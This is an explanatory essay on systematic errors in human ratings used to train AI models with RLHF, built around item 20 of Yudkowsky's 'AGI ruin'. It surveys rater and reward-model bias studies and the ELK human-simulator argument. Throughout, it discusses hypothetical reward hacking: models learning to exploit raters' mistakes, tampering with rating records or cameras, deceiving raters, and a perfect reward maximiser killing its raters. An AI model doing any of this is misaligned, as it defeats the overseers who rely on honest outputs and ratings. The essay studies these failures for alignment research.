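# Systematic errors in human ratings as a failure of outer alignment

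## The claim and the training method it concerns

Developers often want an AI system to do things for which nobody can write down a measure of success, such as giving sound advice or summarising a long document well. A common workaround is to have people judge the system's outputs and train it towards the ones they approve of. People make mistakes when they judge in a hurry or outside their expertise, and if those mistakes follow a pattern, the system may learn the pattern.

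In *AGI ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) drew a harsh conclusion from this. Yudkowsky writes about the risks of AI and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. He posted *AGI ruin* on the forum LessWrong on 5 June 2022. It is a numbered list of reasons why artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do all kinds of intellectual work, would kill everyone if people built it with anything like present methods. Item 20 is in the part on outer and inner alignment.

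Yudkowsky writes in item 20 that the raters, whose judgements train the system, make "systematic errors", which he describes as "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns faithfully from their feedback therefore learns a distorted account of what they want, even though the learning itself is not at fault. The most accurate model of the ratings must also predict the raters' mistakes, so it is partly a model of human psychology, and it correctly predicts high scores for the cases in which people go wrong. Yudkowsky concludes that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised the "referent of rewards" would kill the people who assign the rewards. The referent of rewards is the process that actually produces the ratings, mistakes included. The institute, usually known as MIRI, hosts an edited version of the list in which item 20 has the same wording.

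Experiments can test whether raters' mistakes pass into the training signal. The separate claim that a system which pursued that signal to its limit would kill people rests on an argument about a limit no system has reached.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The method at issue is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form, using simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the clip that showed the better behaviour, typically within three to five seconds. Such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for people to judge in full, so Christiano and colleagues trained a second network to predict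 the contractors' choices and used its scores as the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. This makes RLHF practical, but it also means that nearly all the training relies on a prediction of what people would approve.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to the language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They first trained the model to imitate answers that people had written, then carried out three more steps.

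First, a team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered high for such a complex task.

Next, the developers fit a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number as its score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

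P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here A and B are two responses to the same prompt, r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for them, and P is the probability that a rater picks A over B. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. If A leads by one point, it is about 73%, and if A leads by three points, about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

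Fitting means adjusting the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Developers do this by minimising the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the comparisons. If raters choose A over B three times in four, the best fit scores A higher than B by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1 points. The gap is the same whether A was the better answer or only looked better, because the formula has no term for correctness.

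Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the differences between scores matter, since adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly describes a reward model as a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device", and recommends checking it against comparisons held out of the training data, among other tests. But held-out comparisons normally come from the same raters as the training data, or the same kind of rater, so a reward model does better on this test if it reproduces a mistake they all share.

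The formula allows for a rater sometimes picking the response with the lower score, most often when the two scores are close. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, since people make mistakes even on easy cases. Both allowances cover random errors, which average out over many ratings, but not errors that recur in the same kind of case.

In the last step the developers train the policy, the model that produces the outputs, to score well. Training pushes up the following quantity:

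average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The letter x stands for a prompt, y for the policy's response and r(x, y) for the reward model's score. The policy is π, and π_ref is the model from which this stage of training started. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. A large β keeps the policy close to the starting model, while a small one lets it move further to increase the reward. Ouyang and colleagues included this KL penalty to limit overoptimisation, which means raising the score past the point where real quality stops improving, so they already assumed that the score should not be pushed as high as possible.

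Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer had to come from a text in the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These results show that human ratings carry a good deal of information about what people want, which is consistent with item 20.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to any broader "human values". The contractors had not written the customers' prompts and could misread what a customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues also asked the contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". The training signal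 therefore differed from what the ratings were meant to measure before any rater had made a mistake.

RLHF is now one part of post-training, the stages that follow a language model's initial training on text. In the version of his book dated November 2026, Lambert places it alongside the imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which works in fields such as mathematics and code, where answers can be checked mechanically. Item 20 concerns RLHF, the part that relies on human judgement. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, drop the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the raters' comparisons, which still contain any mistakes the raters make.

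### Why item 20 describes an outer failure

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the distinction between outer and inner alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They treat training as a search through possible networks for one that does well by some objective. They define outer alignment as the problem of closing the gap between that objective and what the programmers intended. The inner alignment problem arises when the search finds a network that is itself an optimiser, because its own objective may differ from the one that guided the search.

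Their example of an inner failure is a maze in which every door is red. A system rewarded for reaching doors might learn to seek red things, and in a new maze with blue doors it would go to any red object instead. The reward was right, but the system learned a different goal.

Other writers apply the inner term more loosely, to any model that fails to pursue what its training signal rewards. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, presents the inner problem as the one that remains even if the reward function is perfect. Item 20 concerns the reverse case. Even if a system pursued its training signal exactly in every situation, and never confused doors with red things, the signal would still reward outputs that raters wrongly approved. The system would therefore aim at the wrong target, and greater skill in pursuing the signal would take it further from the right one. Progress on inner alignment alone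 would not solve this problem.

### Three neighbouring items

An invented case helps to distinguish item 20 in the list from several related difficulties. Suppose a company trains a system to summarise medical trials for doctors, and the raters, who have no time to read the trials, favour summaries that sound confident. The system learns to write confident summaries, even of weak trials. This is the failure in item 20, and it occurs even though the raters are honest and nobody interferes with them.

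In item 16, Yudkowsky argues that training hard on an exact objective does not place that objective inside the system, so the system may never come to aim at ratings. His evidence is that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans do not explicitly pursue that end. The summariser might likewise learn to favour summaries that resemble its training examples, and continue to do so in new settings even where raters would mark them down. This would be a failure of inner alignment, as in the red doors example.

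Item 18 is about the possibility of getting a high reward by acting on the people who give it. Yudkowsky mentions deceiving them, corrupting them, and replacing them with something else that generates the reward. The summariser might gain control of the computer that records the ratings, and even flawless judgement by the raters would not prevent this. Items 18 and 20 overlap on deception, since a summary that fools a rater usually exploits a weakness the rater already had. Item 20 itself opens by calling human operators "fallible, breakable, and manipulable", though only "fallible" belongs wholly to that item.

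Item 19 is more general. Yudkowsky holds that nobody knows how to use rewards or loss functions to direct a system toward particular things in the world, rather than "relatively shallow functions of the sense data and reward". In his example, nobody can specify a webcam image that would appear only in worlds where the people out of shot are safe. Even if the raters in the medical case read every trial and never made a mistake, training would reward text that earns high scores, and nothing in the method would ensure that the system aimed at patients' health.

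These distinctions affect what counts as evidence. For example, a model's tampering with its own scoring program supports item 18 but provides little evidence about whether raters err in predictable ways.

### The argument in four premises

Item 20 leaves one step of its argument to another part of the list. With that step restored, the argument has four premises:

1. Raters err systematically.
2. The best fit to their ratings reproduces the errors.
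3. Fully maximising the fitted ratings is catastrophic.
4. Developers will not remove the errors in time.

Researchers can test premises 1 and 2, which concern people and statistics, on present systems. Premise 3 applies only "If you perfectly learn and perfectly maximize", as Yudkowsky writes, and RLHF as developers practise it does neither. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested predicted the choices of the contractors who had trained them about 72% of the time, roughly as often as those contractors agreed with each other. The KL penalty is designed to limit maximisation, and researchers also dispute whether trained models maximise reward at all. Item 20 therefore does not imply that a model like InstructGPT would harm its raters, and the fact that InstructGPT did not harm them is no evidence against the item. The item also does not estimate how much damage partial learning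 and partial maximisation do.

What the system maximises is also ambiguous. When Ouyang and colleagues trained their policy, each episode consisted of one prompt, one response and one score from the reward model. The policy could not raise that score by influencing the raters, because their comparisons were already in the data. Perfect maximisation in that setting would produce text that the reward model overrates, which might be useless or harmful but is not obviously lethal. Yudkowsky's sentence concerns the rating process in the world, where a system can also get a high rating by controlling whoever or whatever issues it. The lethal reading of premise 3 therefore relies on item 18 and assumes a system able to act on its surroundings. A milder reading, in which the ratings look excellent while the outputs get worse, requires neither item 18 nor that assumption.

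Premise 4 comes from item 3, where Yudkowsky argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try" at running a system intelligent enough to be dangerous, because a failure at that level would kill everyone and leave nobody to learn from it. He grants that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand, and he expects that with unlimited retries people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed. So he does not hold that raters' errors are permanent, and the disagreement is about whether people can correct them in time. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the cycle of collecting fresh comparisons on the current best policy, fitting a new reward model and training again, although most of their own comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Each round gives people a chance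 to notice faults in the last policy that earlier ratings missed. For premise 4 to hold, some of the errors that matter must escape notice through all those rounds, or become dangerous only in a system so capable that no further round is possible.

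## What makes a rater's error systematic

Premise 1 is that raters err systematically, not only at random. A tired rater who clicks the wrong button makes a random error, while a rater who trusts whatever sounds confident makes a systematic one. The Bradley–Terry formula shows how differently these errors affect a reward model.

### How each kind of error changes the fitted scores

Suppose raters compare two answers to a medical question, one plain and correct, the other confident and wrong. The plain answer is truly better by 2 units on the formula's scale, so raters should choose it with probability σ(2), or about 88% of the time. A reward model fitted to enough of these choices will recover the gap, because ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2.

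Now let 20% of the votes flip at random. The plain answer wins if the rater favours it and the vote does not flip, or if the rater favours the other answer and the vote does flip:

0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 ≈ 0.73

The fitted gap, the logarithm of the new odds, falls to about 0.99, but the plain answer still scores higher. The order stays the same for any true gap and any flip rate below one half. Developers who know the flip rate can also recover the original gap.

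Suppose instead that no votes flip, but raters add 3 units to their score for any answer that sounds confident. They then choose the plain answer with probability σ(2 − 3), about 27%, and the fitted gap is −1. The reward model scores the wrong answer higher because it fits the ratings well.

More ratings do not remove the bias. The standard error of the fitted gap is about 0.23 with 100 comparisons and about 0.02 with 10,000, so the estimate only gets closer to −1. Taking the majority vote of five independent raters on each pair can make the result worse. With the bonus for confidence, the plain answer's share drops from 27% to 12%, whereas with random flips it rises from 73% to 87%.

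A smaller bonus is harder to detect. If raters add only 1 unit for confidence, the fitted gap is 1, almost the same as the 0.99 that random flips produced. To distinguish the bonus from random flips, developers need another pair, in which the confident answer is correct and better by 2 units. Random flips shrink that gap to 0.99 as well, while the bonus widens it to 3. For this reason, researchers looking for rater biases try to vary a feature such as tone while holding quality fixed, or measure quality separately.

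Some errors are random in direction but systematic in where they occur. For example, raters might click at random only on medical questions, because those are tiring to read. The measured gaps between good and bad answers would then shrink on medical questions but not on others, and the reward model would give medical accuracy too little weight.

### Errors that researchers have documented in people

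Yudkowsky describes the errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable", and each of these terms can serve as a test of whether an error is systematic. An error is regular if many raters make it in the same direction. It is compactly describable if a short rule covers the cases where it occurs, and predictable if that rule forecasts mistakes in cases nobody has examined.

One of the cleanest examples of systematic error is people's memory of their own pain. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the tip of the instrument stayed still in the rectum for up to three minutes before the doctor removed it. The extra minutes were mildly painful and could not reduce the pain that came before. Patients reported their pain every minute on a ten-point scale, and in the final three minutes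 it averaged 1.7 with the extension and 2.5 without. Afterwards, patients who had the extension rated "the total discomfort from the procedure" 4.4 out of 10, and the others rated it 4.9. The length of the procedure hardly predicted the rating, with a correlation of 0.10.

*When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (1993) describes a similar result for films, some of them very unpleasant. People watched either a short version of a film or one three times as long. A weighted average of their strongest and final feelings predicted their overall rating well, and the film's length did not improve the prediction. Psychologists call these patterns the peak-end rule and duration neglect.

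Duration neglect passes all the tests. Redelmeier and colleagues predicted the direction of the effect before they ran the trial. The peak-end rule has weaker support in their data, where average pain correlated more strongly with the ratings (0.56) than peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33) did. The effect was also modest, at half a point on a scale where patients' ratings typically differed by several times that much. The patients were judging their own experience, so the trial applies to AI training only by analogy, for example to users who rate a long conversation after it ends.

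Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, then marked the answers for factual errors, and the three researchers checked a subset themselves. The researchers marked errors more often in the assertive answers (24.6%) than in the cautious ones (12.5%), but the crowdworkers marked them less often in the assertive answers (2.2%) than in the cautious ones (7.1%).

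The error follows a short rule, which is that people miss more factual errors in assertive text. The rule also held for answers that models wrote without any instruction about tone, which suggests that it would predict mistakes on new material. The exact sizes are less certain, because the researchers checked 300 answers for each type of error, spread over five styles of instruction, and a rate such as 12.5% therefore rests on a handful of faulty answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing for, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

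Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with the overall quality scores that a separate group of crowdworkers gave, though Hosking and colleagues note that good answers may simply come across as more assertive. In an earlier part of the study, factual errors lowered the overall score much less than a refusal to answer did. This is a problem for RLHF because developers usually collect an overall preference and hope that it reflects accuracy.

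Raters also seem to favour answers that agree with the user, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy when a model shows it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs of responses from the AI company Anthropic's public set of human preferences. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic, and fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these labels. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as well as a large preference model trained by other researchers on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

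No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a move from 50% to 56% is a bonus of about 0.24 units, far less than the 3 units in the invented example. A bonus that small can reverse the order of two responses only when they differ in true quality by less than 0.24 units. Otherwise it changes only the size of the gap between them.

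Sharma and colleagues tested how raters judge flattering answers that are also persuasive, using 266 common misconceptions. For each misconception, they produced one response that explained why the user was wrong and one that agreed convincingly, which was the response a preference model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They tended to choose the truthful response, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so they cannot have made these mistakes because they wanted their own views confirmed.

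The strongest challenge to this account comes from Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), whose *From Preference Data to Personalization* points out that agreement is often the right response because users are often right. They used an automated grader on three sets of human preferences to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response endorsed it. The winning response was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had studied, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of responses, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a set of judgements from annotators in five countries. In all three sets, the most common result was that the two responses were equally agreeable.

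Much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate. On valid factual claims, the more agreeable response had an advantage of more than 14 points in both the Anthropic data and Chatbot Arena. On invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, it had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in the Anthropic data, but a disadvantage of 2.3 in Community Alignment. "Raters favour agreement" is therefore too broad to count as a regular error. A narrower rule that names the kind of claim and the group of raters fits better, but a rule that needs many such conditions is no longer very compact. The narrower pattern in Chatbot Arena could still mislead a reward model trained on those votes.

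Length bias is perhaps the easiest to describe, since it takes only a word count. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with the length of an answer until repetition became a problem. Raters make an error when they favour a longer answer whose content is no better. A correlation between length and ratings cannot isolate that error, because a longer answer may also contain more of what the user needs.

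Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, came closer to isolating a bias, in this case a liking for familiar-sounding text. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to like what they have met before and to find easily read text more truthful. They wrote the reward as a sum:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + noise

Here r_true is the real usefulness of response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a language model without preference training assigns to the response, used to measure how typical the text is. If α is positive, raters score the more typical of two equally useful responses higher. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the helpfulness ratings of 6,874 pairs in which both responses had the same correctness rating. They got 0.57 with one language model as π_ref and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07.

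A computer can therefore calculate the bonus for any new response, which makes the bias unusually easy to predict. It may not all be error, though. When two responses are equally correct, the more conventional one can be easier to follow, and a rater who prefers it for its clarity has made no mistake. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can keep this bias, and that the effect persists as preference data grows. The invented confidence bonus behaved the same way.

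These biases mostly look like small distortions of sensible judgements, but the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that this impression is misleading. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue with Eli Tyre about item 20, Wentworth says the word "bias" suggests data that are roughly right, whereas human ratings are "predictably spectacularly far off from what humans actually want" in many situations. An approximate reward would be fine, Wentworth says, if it were approximately right everywhere. The studies above, which measured raters on ordinary outputs from present models, establish that predictable errors exist but do not show errors as large as those Wentworth describes.

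### The same biases in reward models

If raters' errors pass into training, they should show up in reward models, and several do. Reward models are also easier to test than people, because a researcher can change one phrase in thousands of responses and compare the scores. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. Four of the models were at or near the top of a public ranking.

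To measure the penalty for uncertainty, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. When only the correct answer carried this hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it, although honest doubt is better than false confidence. This matches what Hosking and colleagues found in people.

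Fein and colleagues measured each reward model's agreement with the user on only the questions it had answered correctly without help. They added a message in which the user suggested an answer, and the table shows how often each model gave that answer the highest score.

| Reward model | When the user was wrong | When the user was right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
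| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

An ideal model would score 0% in the middle column and 100% in the right column. The best of these models still followed the user to a wrong answer about a quarter of the time, on questions where its own scores had been correct. Sharma and colleagues had found something similar in the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. For 95% of the misconceptions, the preference model scored the persuasive, sycophantic response above a bare correction. A truthful response with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic one, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time.

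Newer reward models do not always favor longer answers. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem and a correct solution in two versions, one concise and one more than twice as long. The older DeBERTa model favored the long version. Several newer models penalized length and sometimes scored a concise wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. Such a penalty is an error in the reward model, but it comes from an attempt to correct the raters' bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a related problem, in which correcting one bias redirects training pressure elsewhere.

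Surface features also cause systematic errors. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies biases that a program can measure by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold type. Fein and colleagues found that the position of an answer in a list affected all five models, with differences of 2 to 28% between positions. They also found that scores correlated weakly with how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

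Some of these faults may not come from the raters. Developers build a reward model from a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some biases to that earlier stage. The table also contains a hint of this. The three Skywork models share a training pipeline but start from different language models, and their rates of agreement with a wrong user range from 24% to 43%. Differences between the raters probably don't explain that spread. The reward models therefore support premise 1 best where a separate study has found the same bias in people, as with confident wording. A bias towards one position in a list may not come from the raters at all.

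### Disagreement, ignorance and unsettled preferences

Some ratings that look like errors have other causes, and they matter because each calls for a different remedy.

Raters may want different things. If 60% of them prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, the fitted reward favours short answers by about 0.4 units. The 40% get a reward that does not suit them, although nobody made a mistake. Such differences can be stable. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) treats them as information about each annotator, and includes a profile of one who often chooses "Neutral" even where the context suggests a stronger view. Averaging this person's labels with everyone else's would hide this consistent pattern.

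High agreement among raters does not show that they are right. In the medical example, two raters without any bias would agree with each other 79% of the time. If both added 5 units for confidence, they would agree 91% of the time, nearly always on the wrong answer, and a developer who used agreement to check quality would think the ratings had improved.

Ignorance is a separate source of error, because a rater can reason well from what is visible and still choose badly. A comment on the LessWrong post *When Your AIs Deceive You* describes the extreme case, in which two situations differ in value but look identical to the observer. No reward that depends only on what the observer sees can then favour the better one. Taking more care would not help, but having more information might. In their dialogue, Tyre suggests that the problem in item 20 would disappear if raters were omniscient, and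 Wentworth broadly agrees. On that view, most of what Yudkowsky calls error comes from a lack of knowledge.

Raters' ignorance often affects a fitted reward in the same way as a systematic error. If raters never see a certain kind of flaw, they give it no weight, and the rule that hidden flaws do not lower a rating is simple and predictable. The studies of raters differ in how much ignorance explains their results. Sharma and colleagues kept their crowdworkers offline to learn how well people judge subjects they do not know. Hosking and colleagues told theirs to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so those crowdworkers could have found many of the errors they missed.

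Raters can also hold false beliefs, which affect their choices just as preferences do. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) shows that if people misunderstand how an environment works, standard methods can treat the misunderstanding as a preference. Suppose a rater wrongly thinks that a robot will slip on a wet floor, and so prefers a clip of it taking a longer route. The reward model may learn a preference for long routes. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that beliefs about the agent's abilities also matter. A rater who doubts that the robot can balance on a narrow bridge may reject a path that a more capable robot should take.

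The hardest case is a rater who has no settled preference to report. Wentworth gives the example of someone who asks for a "flurgle" but is unsure whether it means a chair, a petunia or a volcano. Giving them a petunia does not satisfy the request just because a petunia was one of the options. Tyre replies that training provides far more information than a single vague word, more like a million rounds of twenty questions, and that people's various ideas of happiness overlap. If so, many examples might specify the concept well enough even though nobody can define it.

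Hosking and colleagues found evidence that rating procedures help to create the preferences they record. Some of their crowdworkers looked for specific types of error before giving an overall score, and others gave only the overall score. The first group's overall scores tracked those errors more closely. Looking for errors first seems to have changed what people took into account. Neither group was clearly wrong about its own opinion, so a developer has to choose which set of scores to train on.

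### The standard that makes a rating an error

Calling a rating an error means comparing it with some better judgement, and critics can fairly ask whose. In item 20, Yudkowsky describes the errors as non-random "from the outside standpoint of what we'd hoped to transfer", which makes the designers' intention the standard. But designers usually hope to transfer what people want, so they still need a way to tell a mistaken rating from an accurate report of an odd preference.

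Expert judgement is the obvious standard for checking ordinary raters on questions of fact. Hosking and colleagues used it, with themselves as the experts, and their result is convincing because a claim about the world is true or false whatever the raters think. Expertise is less useful for judging whether a poem is moving or a piece of advice is kind. Experts also have their own habits, and if they share a mistake with ordinary raters, comparing the two won't reveal it.

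Another option is to compare a rating with what the same rater would say given more time. Christiano and colleagues' contractors usually took three to five seconds to compare two clips, and with more time they would surely have changed some of their choices. This standard keeps the rater's own values, and developers can apply it by paying for slower work on a sample. But more time corrects only the errors that come from haste. It would not correct a false belief that the rater sees no reason to check, or help a patient who no longer remembers how long a procedure lasted.

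The most demanding standard is what raters would endorse on reflection, after learning the relevant facts and how they came to their judgement. Wentworth's examples of people misreporting their own happiness show both the appeal and the difficulties of this standard. Wentworth gives several from memory, so they are illustrations more than evidence.

Some systematic errors are plain mistakes. Wentworth recalls that a long daily commute harms people's happiness far more than they expect, while a crippling injury or the death of a loved one usually does less lasting harm than expected. Someone who takes a job expecting not to mind the commute, and is later miserable because of it, would agree that the forecast was wrong. A reader of the dialogue adds social desirability bias, the habit of giving the answer that sounds good. The reader expects most people to say that no cost is too high to save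 one child from leukaemia. Most would probably accept a limit once they considered the other children the same money could save.

Other examples are less clear. Wentworth describes a day at a theme park where queues take up 95% of the time but only about 30% of the memory. One visitor might reflect on this and decide the day was worse than it seemed. Another might reply that the memory is what lasts, and that a few splendid moments are worth the queues. They have the same facts but disagree about whether a good day is one people enjoy at the time or one they are glad to remember.

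The colonoscopy trial raises the same question. Patients rated their "total discomfort", and a rating that ignores duration gets the total wrong. Yet Redelmeier and colleagues wanted patients to have the milder memory, since it might make them more willing to return for a procedure that can save lives. In the extended group 53% came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, though it became statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical histories. The milder rating is an error if it is meant to estimate pain, but it may not be if it is meant to show what the patient would choose to go through again.

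Some conflicts between a person's desires may survive any amount of reflection. Wentworth mentions mixed feelings, in which part of a person wants something and another part does not, and "wanting to want", such as a wish to enjoy exercise. The person may never resolve such a conflict, or may resolve it differently depending on which considerations come up first. In either case, they have no final preference that a rating could get wrong.

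Premise 1 does not depend on settling these cases. A rater who approves a false statement because it sounds confident has made an error by all of these standards: an expert would reject the statement, a careful second look would often reveal the error, and the rater would withdraw the approval on learning the truth. The evidence for premise 1 is therefore strongest for factual errors and weakest for matters of taste and judgements about what makes a life go well.

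Developers cannot observe what raters would endorse on reflection, and they cannot infer it from the ratings. Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to separate a person's preferences from their faulty reasoning. Raters who vote for a confident wrong answer may want the truth and misjudge it, or they may like confidence for its own sake, and the votes fit both explanations equally well. To choose between them, a developer needs evidence beyond the votes, such as a fact check or the raters' reaction when they learn that the answer was false.

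## Whether a well-fitted model learns the errors or the intention

Premise 2 is that the best fit to people's ratings reproduces their errors. This holds for an ideal learner because training reduces a loss that is lowest when the model's predictions match how often raters choose each answer, mistakes included. In the earlier medical example, the bonus for confidence left the plain, correct answer with only 27% of the votes. A model that predicts 27% has an average loss of 0.58 on such pairs, compared with 1.59 for a model that predicts 88%, the share the answer would win on its merits.

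The push toward learning the raters' errors can be weak, though. If one pair in 100 has this feature, the more truthful model's average loss over all the data is only 0.01 higher. A learner that compared every possible model would still find the better fit, but real training starts from a network already trained on a lot of text, makes a limited number of small adjustments, and often stops before reaching the closest possible fit. Critics of item 20 can accept the mathematics and deny that it describes the models developers actually get.

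Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, raises a broader objection by comparing a loss function to a chisel. It shapes a network through many small adjustments but does not define what the finished network will try to do. On that view, the description in item 20 of a system that will "faithfully learn a function" from feedback is misguided from the start. Many different networks can fit the same ratings about equally well, and they may behave differently on cases the ratings never covered.

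### Two kinds of generalisation

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 RLHF paper, had described two such networks in a 2015 post, *Two Kinds of Generalization*. Suppose people label videos by what they contain, and a developer trains a system on the labels. The system might learn to predict which label a person would assign by modeling the person. Or it might learn to link descriptions directly to videos, roughly as a human brain does, using a model like the one in the person's head. It would then use the concept of an apple much as people do.

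Christiano's test case is a video that shows only a line of text, offering the viewer $100 to classify the video as an apple. Some people would take the money. If the label predictor has learned enough about people to predict this, it outputs "apple". The concept user outputs something else because the video shows no apple.

On ordinary videos of fruit, the two systems give nearly the same labels, so a developer who tested only on such videos could not tell which one training had produced. The difference matters when someone searches for the input with the highest "apple" score. A powerful enough search on the label predictor would find bribes, threats and anything else that gets a person to press the button. The concept user can also make mistakes. If it works as a brain does, it may take a wax apple for a real one, but there is no reason for a bribe to raise its score.

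Christiano expected the result to depend on the kind of search. A search for the simplest program that fits the labels would tend to find the label predictor, because a short program can run long enough to work through how a person would react. A search for a small circuit would tend to find the concept user, because a small circuit has to reach its answer in few steps. Training a neural network doesn't closely resemble either search. The network has a fixed amount of computation for each input, which favours the concept user, but it may also have learned a lot about people before training on ratings begins.

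Wentworth argues, through an invented pessimist in a LessWrong dialogue, that this earlier learning makes matters worse. The link between a bribe and a label is simple enough for people to notice, so a system with a roughly human sense of simplicity should learn it too, especially since internet training data includes plenty about bribery. The dialogue's optimist had already asked GPT-4 how to win good ratings, and incentives for mislabelling came seventh on its list of eight. The optimist took this only as a sign that such reasoning appears on the internet. A model can contain a good account of how raters go wrong without using it to choose its own outputs.

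This changes what premise 2 has to establish. Current language models clearly contain a good deal of information about human error. The premise holds only if training on ratings connects that information to the model's scores or answers, but it doesn't specify how strong the connection will be.

### The human simulator and the direct translator

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) applied the same contrast to cases where people cannot see enough to label correctly. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a plan of action to predict what the camera will show next. People look at the predicted footage and approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe.

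Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look perfect. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. The developers therefore add a reporter, a component that reads this state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be confident of the right answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in harder ones.

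To analyse this, Christiano and colleagues treat both the predictor and the person as Bayes nets, which are sets of variables linked by probabilities. The reporter could turn out in either of two ways:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator checks where the diamond is and works out whether that place is inside the vault.
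- A human simulator takes only the footage and the plan, and calculates what a person who saw them would conclude.

Both reporters mention the tampering when it is obvious. When no person could detect it, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

Christiano and colleagues agree with item 20 about mistaken labels. If the person ever makes a mistake, training favors the simulator over the translator, because only the simulator copies the mistake. They note that Yudkowsky had made this point in an earlier essay. They read Yudkowsky as tentatively optimistic about the machine learning of the time, but worried that for a sufficiently powerful AI, the best classifier of someone's button presses would always involve a model of the person pressing the button.

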